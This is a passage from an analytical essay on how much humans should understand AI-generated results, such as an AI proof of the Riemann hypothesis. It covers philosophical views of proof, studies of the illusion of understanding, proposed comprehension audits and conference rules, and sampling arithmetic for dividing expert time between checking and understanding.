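Mathematical results are safer in this respect, because a theorem includes the conditions under which it holds. Anyone who can read the theorem can tell from it whether it applies, but not what happens when a condition fails. For example, the theorem that four colors are enough for any flat map doesn't show that some maps on the surface of a doughnut need seven.

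Adapting a result without understanding it is harder still. Aristotle observed that a person who knows from experience that chicken is healthy will do more good than a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. But when there is no chicken, the first person doesn't know what to buy instead. Someone who also knows that chicken is healthy because it is lean can choose another lean meat. The same problem can be much larger in drug design. Chemists trying to remove a drug's side effect might be able to put any of five chemical groups at each of ten places on the molecule, which gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions to consider. If they understand the drug well enough to know that only two of those places affect the side effect, they need to consider only 25 versions.

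Finding the next question doesn't always require understanding. In *Re: Riemann*, Borretti (2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement of the Riemann proof, in which Alpöge says that the method "easily extends much further" and already settles the generalized hypothesis. He could see this before he had mastered the whole argument, but he didn't have to invent the questions because mathematicians had named the broader hypotheses long before. Galois, by contrast, had to see what the familiar formulas for equations had in common before he could find a criterion for equations of every degree.

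### Is it still a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), De Toffoli and Duede argued that AI is changing the notion of proof. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could share those ideas with other mathematicians. This gave proofs a special authority, because readers could in principle check them without taking anyone's word. They hold that proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. In its introduction to their article, the magazine goes further and says they redefine a proof as something that gives people insight, which it says AI proofs have not done.

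We can test whether this claim is about value or only about the word "proof" by supposing that everyone agrees to call the Riemann proof a certificate. They can still agree that the hypothesis is true, that hundreds of theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and that in early December nobody could explain the hardest step. Renaming the proof therefore doesn't settle what mathematicians have gained or what they still lack.

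*Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli 2020), an earlier paper by one of the two philosophers, gives a more exact definition. It defines a proof as a correct deductive argument from accepted premises that is shareable, meaning that people with the right training could grasp its content and supposed correctness. De Toffoli says this is not necessarily the only or best definition. Nobody needs to have grasped the argument yet, and a community may grasp it in parts, so the classification of finite simple groups qualifies. The Riemann proof may qualify too, if specialists turn out to be able to work through it. It would then have been a proof on the day of its release, when nobody understood it, so the definition doesn't identify what was missing that day.

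De Toffoli has a substantial reason for requiring shareability, since mathematicians make mistakes and others must be able to find them. In 1910, Max Dehn published an argument for a result about three-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians accepted it until Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in 1929, and nobody published a correct proof until 1957. De Toffoli thinks it plausible that Dehn was justified in his belief before 1929, because he had exposed a careful argument to public scrutiny. *Mathematical Justification without Proof* (De Toffoli, 2025) defends the general claim that some incorrect arguments can justify a mathematical belief.

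On this view, Dehn had a kind of justification that someone who merely trusts Lean's result on the Riemann hypothesis presumably lacks, even though Dehn's argument was wrong and Lean's result is correct. De Toffoli allows that people can be justified in believing a theorem on testimony, but she expects more of those who vouch for it. That standard is sensible when readers have to find the errors, but it matters much less when results are already known to be correct.

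Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve mathematicians' purposes. Incorrect arguments can introduce fruitful methods, and correct ones can be trivial or impossible to follow. This seems right, but they also say that proofs nobody can understand "do not contribute to the activity mathematicians are engaged in". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood would still contribute, because mathematicians could drop the condition from the theorems that assume it. The Clay Institute could reasonably withhold its prize until people understood the proof, but number theorists could use the result in the meantime.

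### An AI that answers follow-up questions

Suppose the AI system that found a result can also answer questions about it, such as whether pneumonia predictions are safe to use for deciding who goes home, or which version of a drug chemists should try. Users can then manage without understanding the result if the system's answers are always correct and it also gives warnings without being asked. The warnings are necessary because hospital staff who don't know why asthma matters won't think to ask about it.

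Users would still depend on having the system. Goldman's espresso drinker can expect a good cup tomorrow only if the machine is still there, and Heidari and Mohseni point out that nobody could carry on the oracle's work if someone withdrew it. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) estimates that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years and depends on a tradition of apprenticeship, so a society that had lost its experts could not replace them quickly. Backup copies and rival systems would reduce the risk with less effort than teaching people millions of results. But some people would still need the basic skills of each field to rebuild it, and they could learn those skills from results that humans already understand.

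An AI system that could teach people why a result holds would do more than one that only answered practical questions. If an expert could learn any result in an afternoon, people would lose little by waiting to understand a result until they needed to, except in an emergency that left no time to learn it.

AI systems can't yet explain every result. Tao complained in August 2026 that AI-written mathematics often fails to relate a result to earlier work or to give an overview that helps readers decide whether to continue. He expects considerable improvement, although good exposition is harder to define as a target than a verified proof. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* raises the more serious possibility that AI systems will express what they know in concepts that don't correspond to human ones. If that happens, no explanation would be short enough to follow in an afternoon, and perhaps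 none would work at all. So far, the Riemann proof hasn't been such a case, since people could describe its plan in familiar mathematical terms within two weeks.

Weatherall and Wolfson think something would be missing even if AI systems posed interesting questions, wrote readable proofs and adjusted to mathematicians' feedback. They argue that the systems would be proving theorems for the wrong reasons, because in human mathematics new ideas grow out of a deeper understanding of old ones and engagement with other people's work. This argument is less convincing. If mathematicians understand an AI system's theorem and get new ideas from it, they are doing what Weatherall and Wolfson value, whatever led the system to the theorem. If they don't understand it, that is a loss, but the system's reasons for proving the theorem don't add to it.

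### Choosing among true answers

The argument from self-government is also weaker when results are reliable. Voters already decide on vaccines and power stations without knowing how either works. They mainly need to know what each choice would do, what it would cost, and who would bear the risks. If they can learn this from reliable results, they lose little by not knowing why those results hold.

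Heidari and Mohseni have a better argument for letting people set the goals. Even if an AI system could predict an election with certainty, they say, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. In the same way, people should decide which questions science pursues, even if a machine could predict their choice. But this argument doesn't show that people must also understand the results, since they can decide what they want from medicine without understanding every treatment.

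Correct answers can still mislead people by leaving things out. Suppose a town asks an AI system how to reduce flood damage and gets five correct results about dams and walls, but none about moving houses to higher ground. The error rate is zero because missing results don't count as errors. Someone who understands floods could notice the omission. Asking a second system won't help if it leaves out the same option.

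This danger grows as people become able to do more. Evans and Duede write in *After science* that the human ability to control nature is starting to outpace human understanding of it. A town that can redirect a river has more options than one that can only build a wall, and could do great harm by choosing badly. So even when results are reliable, there is a good case for understanding those that bear on large public decisions. The same argument gives hardly any reason to understand why Connes's conjecture is false.

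### Wanting to know why

Understanding a result is valuable for its own sake, even when the result is reliable. Park gives the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. A calculator gives 5,050, and nobody doubts it. But if we write the numbers in a row and then backwards underneath, each of the hundred columns adds up to 101. The two rows together make 10,100, and one row is half of that. Seeing this doesn't make us more certain of the answer, but most people are glad to know it.

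Mathematicians can lose the pleasure of discovering a result even if they later come to understand it. In the announcement that Borretti quotes, Alpöge calls the Riemann hypothesis "a principal guiding light" and says it is natural to feel its loss. As a student, he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later. No mathematician can now be the first to prove it, but Alpöge and others can still learn why it is true, perhaps with an AI system's help.

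It is hard to say how much understanding for its own sake is worth, or who should pay for it. There is already more good mathematics than anyone could learn in a lifetime, so ten million unexplained results don't take away any understanding people could have enjoyed before. Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that the value of understanding might justify individuals doing science, but not funders paying for slower science. They rely on all three of their reasons to answer it. Still, governments pay for telescopes to study galaxies too distant to affect anyone, so the public is evidently willing to spend something on understanding alone.

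## How can one tell whether anyone has understood a result?

The best way to find out whether someone understands a result is to ask them questions they haven't prepared for, and not let an AI system answer for them. People's own judgments of how well they understand a result are unreliable, though much easier to collect, so anyone who pays for understanding, or relies on experts who claim to have it, needs something closer to an examination.

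### How a zip works

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this. Participants were taught to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, including zips and can openers. They next wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

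The illusion was weaker for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who can't name a country's capital notices at once, but a mechanism has many layers, and people can easily mistake knowing the top one for knowing them all. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work, since "How does this work?" can mean either. A mathematician who has applied a theorem for years could likewise mistake knowing how to use it for knowing why it is true.

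People also judge their own understanding partly by whether others understand. In an experiment with nearly 300 participants, *You Understand, So I Understand* found that people rated their understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they heard that scientists understood it, and 2.70 when they heard that scientists didn't. So if a field labels a finding as verified but not understood, as Heidari and Mohseni propose, the label may also make readers more modest about their own understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts, plausibly but without measurements, that such illusions will grow as outside sources, including AI, become easier to consult.

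### Do AI explanations help people, or only feel helpful?

Some recent experiments can't show whether people understood a result, because they measured only how people rated their own understanding or trust. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, gave 1,000 people information about medical software for insomnia or smoking. Half read the manufacturer's text and half read a version simplified by an AI model. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of their own understanding rose from 1.29 to 1.61 among readers of the simplified insomnia text, and from 1.34 to 1.38 among readers of the manufacturer's version. The study didn't test what people had learned, and Seo and colleagues say that future studies need to. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) likewise found that AI-written explanations of charts raised 128 people's ratings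 of their understanding and trust.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 85 people, mostly students, to learn a university-level concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one of three versions designed to make them think harder. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 when tested, the lowest score of the four groups. Users of a version built around self-explanation rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36.

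The differences in scores on the concept were small enough to be due to chance. On the puzzle, however, people whose chatbot guided them with hints scored 45 per cent higher than users of the ordinary chatbot, a statistically significant difference. The experiment shows that asking people how well they understood would have been a poor way to choose between the four designs. It can't show that a chatbot makes people more overconfident than a textbook does, because every group used AI.

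AI explanations can also help people. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people did better on a comprehension test with interactive AI summaries than with fixed ones that people had written. It isn't clear why, since the AI summaries were also shorter and people who sent more messages didn't gain more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI system's answers were right. Those who couldn't solve a problem judged much better with an explanation than with the answer alone, but those who already knew how to solve it did best with no explanation.

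So an explanation may help a newcomer and distract an expert, and the reader's confidence doesn't reveal which has happened.

### Seven questions about a proof

Researchers in mathematics education have tests for whether students understand a proof. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues set out a widely used framework with seven kinds of question. Here is how those questions might apply to the proof by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n².

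| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | What does the claim say when n is 3? |
| Logical status | In the step from n to n + 1, which sum does the proof assume and which does it derive? |
| Justification | Why is the next odd number 2n + 1? |
| Summary | What is the main idea, in a sentence or two? |
| Structure | What would go wrong without the case of n = 1? |
| Illustration | What does the step look like when n is 7? |
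| Transfer | Can you use the same method to add up the first n even numbers? |

A reader can answer the questions about meaning, logical status and justification from a line or two of the proof, but has to consider the whole argument to answer the others. For the sum of the first n even numbers, the reader has to notice that the sums 2, 6, 12 and 20 fit the formula n(n + 1), and then show that adding the next even number, 2(n + 1), gives (n + 1)(n + 2).

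Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) used tests of this kind to check whether students understand a proof better when it presents the overall plan before the details. They found no benefit, though many people had expected one. This is a good reason to test explanations of machine-made proofs on readers instead of assuming that a clearer layout helps.

However, someone could answer all seven questions about the induction without seeing why the result holds. To test whether they see why, an examiner has to ask about something the proof doesn't mention, such as which numbers add up to cubes in the same way.

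Another method uses summaries instead of questions. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, asked people to summarise a proof they had in front of them, and judges compared the summaries in pairs. Enough comparisons produce a ranking. Davies found the method reliable, and argues that proof comprehension among early undergraduates is a single ability, in which case seven kinds of question may be more than a teacher needs. Understanding is probably not a single ability in research, since Heidari and Mohseni expect researchers who rely on AI to stay able to explain results while losing the ability to criticise them. A ranking doesn't establish how good a summary must be for its writer to count as understanding the proof, and an AI system could write the summary for anyone who did the task at home.

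### An examination in person

Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations for researchers at AI companies. They note Anthropic's report that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development by August 2026. "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work, which a person can do without understanding the result.

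Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit in which auditors, preferably from outside the company, follow its work for months. The auditors choose a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change in how the company trains a model. They may choose it at random, because it is important or new, or because few people seem to have reviewed it. They study the code and records without telling the team. They can use AI to learn about the work, but they must eventually understand it well enough to conduct the examination themselves.

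The auditors then call a meeting soon enough that the team has no time to learn what it should already have known. They ask for up to about ninety minutes what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. It must also say when an answer rests on something it learned after finishing the work. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything.

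The required depth of understanding depends on the subject. The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the software and the process it followed. It needs to know the main findings and the analysis of the results well. It doesn't have to explain a trained AI model's behaviour any better than the industry as a whole can.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure, which pauses dependent releases, including for use inside the company. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for failing, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

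Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and promotes the best. The team leader describes the design fluently and defends it well. An auditor asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the leader says the software excludes that run. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

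In the other case, an engineer can't explain a six-point swing in a test score. He lists three possible causes, says he reran the test, and admits that he can't justify leaving out the first result. He passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did and what he doesn't know. This standard distinguishes ignorance from poor judgment and gives people less reason to hide problems, but a pass is only weak evidence that the conclusions are right.

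The depth requirements suit software better than mathematics or science. A company can control a system safely if its staff know the design and how it fails, even if they are only familiar with the findings. With a theorem, people want to understand the finding and why it holds, so an audit of mathematicians would need to demand the most depth on those and could let them skim routine calculations.

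### Seventeen audits

Random audits of understanding follow the same arithmetic as random checks of correctness. If a team doesn't understand a quarter of its contributions, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷), and nine are enough for a 90 per cent chance. Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 as a modest budget for three months.

If all 17 audits end in a pass, the auditors can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the team fails to understand less than about 16 per cent of its work. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, 17 audits have a 58 per cent chance of finding any failures. If exactly one of the 17 audits finds a failure, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 29 per cent. Auditing suspicious contributions instead of random ones finds problems sooner but makes the failure rate look higher than it is.

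The audits measure understanding but do little to spread it. If the company made 1,000 contributions in those three months, 17 audits would leave people's understanding of nearly all of them unchanged, although the teams that failed would go back and study theirs.

Bodkin and colleagues hope that the prospect of an audit will make everyone take more care to understand their work. It might, but only up to a point. If a team's AI agents produce five times as much as its members have time to study, the team would have to produce less or find quicker ways to learn. A strict audit would therefore protect the understood share mostly by limiting N, the number of results, and only partly by raising K, the number that people come to understand. Limiting results would slow companies that are racing to build better AI, and Bodkin and colleagues name competitive pressure as a risk to the scheme.

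### Fewer comments per line

No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet, so Bodkin and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of declining attention. They counted the comments that human reviewers attached to specific lines of public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026.

In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes without traces of AI and 1.4 on changes with them. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without traces of AI. For the 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share reviewed fell from about half to a fifth, although it fell much less in projects that were active throughout the period.

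Most of the drop in comments per line came from changes getting longer. According to the monthly figures, the average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Some of the extra lines may be in automatically generated files, which nobody would comment on.

This is good evidence that people aren't keeping up with the volume of code, but weaker evidence about whether they understand it. A reviewer can study a change closely without commenting, and AI reviewers may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. The organisations' public projects may also differ from the private work of leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat low comment rates as a reason to look more closely, and say that healthy rates don't prove understanding.

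### Videos and chalk talks

Academic institutions have started to test understanding too. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for its 2027 meeting that limit each author to five submissions and make submissions public, with their authors' names. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and that a conference gains little from speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

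Authors also have to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the authors overcame the difficulties. They may use AI to prepare the talk, but an author must present it and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC's two previous meetings each attracted about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and STOC lists 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take about 690 hours to watch once, or about seven hours per person if the 99-member programme committee divided them equally.

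Unlike an audit, this rule applies to every paper, so it could create some understanding of each one, because at least one author has to prepare a talk. But nobody asks the speaker questions. Someone could read out a script written by an AI system, and the team leader in the invented audit would have made an excellent video. STOC could make bluffing riskier by calling a random tenth of the authors for ten minutes of live questions. With two reviewers on each call, that would take about 56 hours.

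Hiring committees face the same problem with fewer people to examine. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who suggest that committees let each candidate choose at most three works from July 2026 onwards to be considered along with any earlier works. The group also suggests testing more thoroughly whether the candidate understands these works, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard. Fortnow points out that other evidence is becoming less useful, because candidates will carefully word their accounts of how they used AI once they know that committees judge them on it, and many recommendation letters now seem to be written by AI.

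Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, notes that considering only three of a candidate's papers is already common in Europe, where institutions adopted such limits to stop people counting publications. The limit also leaves time to question candidates in depth. But candidates will choose the papers they know best, so someone with thirty AI-written papers could study three of them thoroughly and pass. That may be fine for a department that wants a capable colleague, but treating those three as representative would badly overstate how much of the candidate's output anyone understands.

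Tao suggests the strictest rule, that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed talk on it for experts. He would regard a proof that nobody can properly explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

Under this rule, a journal would have turned away the Riemann proof in November 2026, since Alpöge admitted that he hadn't mastered much of the argument. That seems reasonable for a journal, which exists partly to help people learn. But the rule would do harm if it also stopped people from announcing results, because number theorists could use the Riemann result before anyone understood its proof. A field can avoid this by letting anyone post a verified proof and reserving journals, prizes and conference talks for people who can explain a proof. For a result as broad as the Riemann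 proof, the field might also have to accept a joint talk by several specialists.

### Coached answers and nervous experts

Whether coaching is a problem depends on what the examination is for. An AI company wants to know whether its staff understood a system when they approved it. Last-minute study would hide that they didn't, so Bodkin and colleagues give short notice. Coaching isn't a problem for a journal, because an author who studies a machine-made proof until they can answer any question an expert asks understands it, even if they studied it only the week before.

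Someone can rehearse answers without studying the result, and follow-up questions are the main defence against this. Questions about what would happen in a new case work particularly well, since Dellsén and others treat the ability to predict this as part of understanding. A computer can often mark the answers, which helps when a result is so new that no examiner fully understands it. For example, the examiner might ask what a program will do with an unusual input and then run the program, or ask which steps of a proof would fail without a certain assumption and then check the answer in Lean.

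Examiners can also confuse fluency with understanding. A confident speaker may hide a gap in understanding, while a nervous expert, or one speaking a second language, may seem not to know the subject. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for this, and to repeat each answer in their own words so that the speaker can correct them. In a trial of the scheme, two auditors would grade separately, with a target of 90 per cent agreement. But the auditors may agree because a fluent speaker impressed them both. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the trial found no gaps in understanding, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had missed the gaps.

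Planted impostors could show whether auditors can recognise understanding, much as planted errors can test people who check results. An organiser could pick 20 people who had no part in a contribution, give each a day with an AI tutor to prepare a convincing performance, and mix them in with the real teams. If the auditors passed most of them, a pass would be weak evidence of understanding, unless further tests showed that a day was enough to learn the work properly. The organiser could also include quiet experts to see how often the auditors fail people who do understand.

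### What it costs to count

The proposed trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or roughly 52 hours per audit. That is about five times the 10 hours that a check for correctness takes in the field with 100,000 expert hours. The auditors would spend most of the time preparing, because they have to understand the work before they can tell whether anyone else does.

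Fortnow suggests that an AI system could interview job candidates about their research, although he expects departments to feel uneasy about it. One could test an AI examiner by planting impostors among the people it questions. If it reliably identified them, it could question far more people than human experts have time for.

Even if each examination took little work, sampling from all the results would be a poor way to measure a tiny understood share. If people understand 485 results out of 10 million, a random sample of 299 has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of including even one of them. It is better to sample from the results that somebody claims to understand. If experts claim to understand 485 results, and 35 of a random 50 claims pass an audit, the number they actually understand is probably between about 270 and 390. The 50 audits would take 2,600 hours, enough time for the experts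 to learn 13 more results. The count would miss anyone who understood a result without saying so, but the field would no longer rely only on its members' word for what they understand.

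## How should expert time be divided between checking and understanding?

Experts should spend a small part of their time checking a random sample of results, and most of the rest trying to understand results they choose deliberately. Suppose that 100 of a year's 10,000 results are central, meaning that much other work will depend on them. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of these, and most of the others would be minor results that nobody uses again. This sample is fine for estimating an error rate, which counts minor and central results equally. But if the experts spent 200 hours understanding each of the 300, they would use 60,000 hours and leave about 97 central results unexplained. Studying only the 100 central results would be just as unhelpful for checking, because it would reveal nothing about the other 9,900.

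### Which results to understand first

Heidari and Mohseni rank findings by how much harm a failure would do, how many others depend on them, and how much they bear on people's goals. This ranking leaves out how much else a finding would explain and how long people would take to learn it.

The time needed to understand a result can change its place in the order. If one result is six times as important as a typical one but takes 2,000 hours to understand instead of 200, experts could use the same time to understand ten typical results, which together would matter more. Taken too far, this reasoning would postpone the hardest proofs forever. It works better for the middle of the list than for the top. Misuse of a single result at the top might kill people, so somebody should understand it however long that takes.

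People are also more likely to keep understanding a result if they can learn it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025) argues that a machine's discovery lasts among people only if they can recognise that it works better, learn it from one another and pass it on. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, changed how people play, and a player can try a new kind of move in the next game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues which found that human players have improved since AlphaGo's win. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well, but it hasn't given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. Its predictions don't come with a rule that a biologist could apply to the next protein.

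### Four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used learnability to select ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. They searched it for ideas that human players lacked, and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

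AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and a search procedure compares possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one, and looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every move:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the lists of numbers for the two lines after t moves. If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights may satisfy the inequality, so they chose the one whose absolute values had the smallest sum, which tends to leave only a few nonzero weights. Each solution was a candidate chess concept.

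They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero. The student could play chess but, in positions illustrating the concept, chose the same move as the finished version less than 20 per cent of the time. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage, including the search for a suitable student, removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Next, they tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept more accurately than patterns from human games. That removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. At these rates, about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

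Each grandmaster tried puzzles that illustrated three or four of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
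| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could attack it, then moved it to the natural square once the pawn had advanced. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's position and lets White later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

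The evidence is thin, and Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which they report as statistically significant. The evidence looks weaker under a cruder test that counts only rises and falls. If the lesson had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so the gain may have come from an easier second set or from players learning to look for strange moves. Each player also saw different concepts, so the study can't show whether other players could learn a concept that one player learned.

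The scores also measure only whether the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could explain them, so they are evidence of partial understanding at most. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests teaching such concepts through conversation. The AI system would give examples and quiz the person to find gaps, and the person would then have to predict whether the concept applied to a new position. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar test for science, which is whether researchers taught by an AI system can solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

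A teachability filter could save expert time in mathematics. An organiser could give a weaker AI model an explanation of a new proof, see whether the model can now solve related problems it had failed to solve, and send experts the proofs that pass. But somebody would have to test the filter on people first, because five of the 13 concepts that passed it in chess did not improve the grandmasters' scores.

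### Labels for the rest

Most results will have to wait for experts to try to understand them, and experts will never get to some. Heidari and Mohseni propose that any paper reporting an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds. They prefer this to rules about how researchers may use AI in private, because nobody can check whether researchers follow such rules, whereas people can expose a false claim of understanding by asking questions.

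The labels could also help experts choose what to study. Authors would separate the references they have read and understood from those they only consulted. If they also declared, in a form that computers can read, which unexplained findings their arguments rely on, a program could count the papers that rely on each finding and show which ones a field relies on most. Use is an imperfect guide to importance, as the figures from Mathlib illustrate. Reviewers would still have to ask whether the labels are true, because a program can't check that.

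A label would be more useful if it listed which parts of a result people can explain, who can explain them, and when somebody last confirmed this, since the only expert may have retired. A yes-or-no label would be too coarse for a result like the Riemann proof, which people understood only in part.

Labels are less drastic than Tao's rule against publishing results that their authors can't explain, and they might even attract people to the work of explaining them. Mathematicians have long used lists of open problems to decide what to work on, and a list of theorems that are proved but unexplained could serve the same purpose. But a company can post its results online without labels, and Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that the scientific community's norms don't bind AI companies the way they bind researchers.

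### One scheme for both aims

Experts can estimate the error rate and study the central results in the same year, as long as they keep the two groups separate in the arithmetic. Say they study all 100 central results closely and check a random 300 of the other 9,900. They find 2 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. Since they checked one in 33 of the ordinary results, each error they found there stands for 33. The estimate for the whole collection is

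2 + 3 × 33 = 101 errors, or 1.01 per cent.

Pooling the 400 results gives an error rate of 5 in 400, or 1.25 per cent. This is too high because the central results, which had twice the error rate of the others, make up a quarter of the pooled results but only a hundredth of the collection. Even the correct estimate is rough, because three errors in 300 checks are compatible with an error rate among the ordinary results of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

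In the field with 100,000 expert hours, understanding the central results would take 20,000 hours and the random checks 3,000. The remaining 77,000 hours are enough to understand another 385 results, for a total of 485, the same as before. The scheme therefore determines which results experts understand first without reducing how many they understand.

The experts have to assign results to groups before they know which ones are wrong. If someone moved the three wrong results in the random sample to the central group because they were interesting, the experts would count five errors among 103 central results and none among the 297 left in the sample. Their estimated error rate would drop from 1.01 to 0.05 per cent, even though no one had corrected anything.

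The random sample can also test the experts' judgment of what is central. After each check, they could ask whether the result should have been on the list of 100. If they say yes for 6 of the 300, the list probably omits about 198 such results (6 × 33). The experts may never find these omissions if they study only what they already consider important.

Comparing the two groups is harder because a 200-hour study may catch mistakes that a 10-hour check misses. If the long studies catch every error and the short checks catch only half, the three errors found in the sample imply that it contained six. The estimated total would then be 2 + 6 × 33 = 200 errors, or 2 per cent, and the central results would be no less reliable than the rest. To measure the difference, a separate team could give each central result an ordinary 10-hour check before the long study begins. That would take 1,000 hours,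 so experts could understand five fewer results. But with only two errors a year to compare, it would take a long time to learn much, and planting errors would be quicker.

### Thirty-three error rates

Checking takes only 3 per cent of the experts' time as long as people accept a single error rate for everything. That rate can be low even when the results in one field are often wrong. If a collection contains 33 fields of equal size, and the results in one are wrong 20 per cent of the time while those in the others are never wrong, the overall rate is only 0.6 per cent.

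In a year with 10 million results, setting a separate 1 per cent limit for each field takes about 300 clean checks per field.

| Separate error rates | Hours spent checking | Results people can understand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 485 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 425 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 350 |
| 20 | 60,000 | 200 |
| 33 | 99,000 | 5 |

Measuring one more error rate takes time in which people could have understood 15 results. That is clearly worthwhile for doses of medicines, but much less obviously so for a branch of pure mathematics where mistakes do little harm before somebody finds them. A field could also accept a looser limit on its error rate. Ninety-nine checks that find no errors are enough for a limit of 3 per cent, and doing that many in all 33 fields would take 32,670 hours and leave time to understand 336 results.

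The table treats all hours as interchangeable, but a group theorist can't check a drug trial. If the experts were spread evenly, each field would have about 3,030 hours, enough to either establish its own error rate or understand 15 results, but not both. I expect many small fields would do neither properly. They might do better to share checking with neighbouring fields, accepting a less specific error rate, and keep most of their hours for understanding. That would also help keep their checkers competent.

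### Who pays for digestion?

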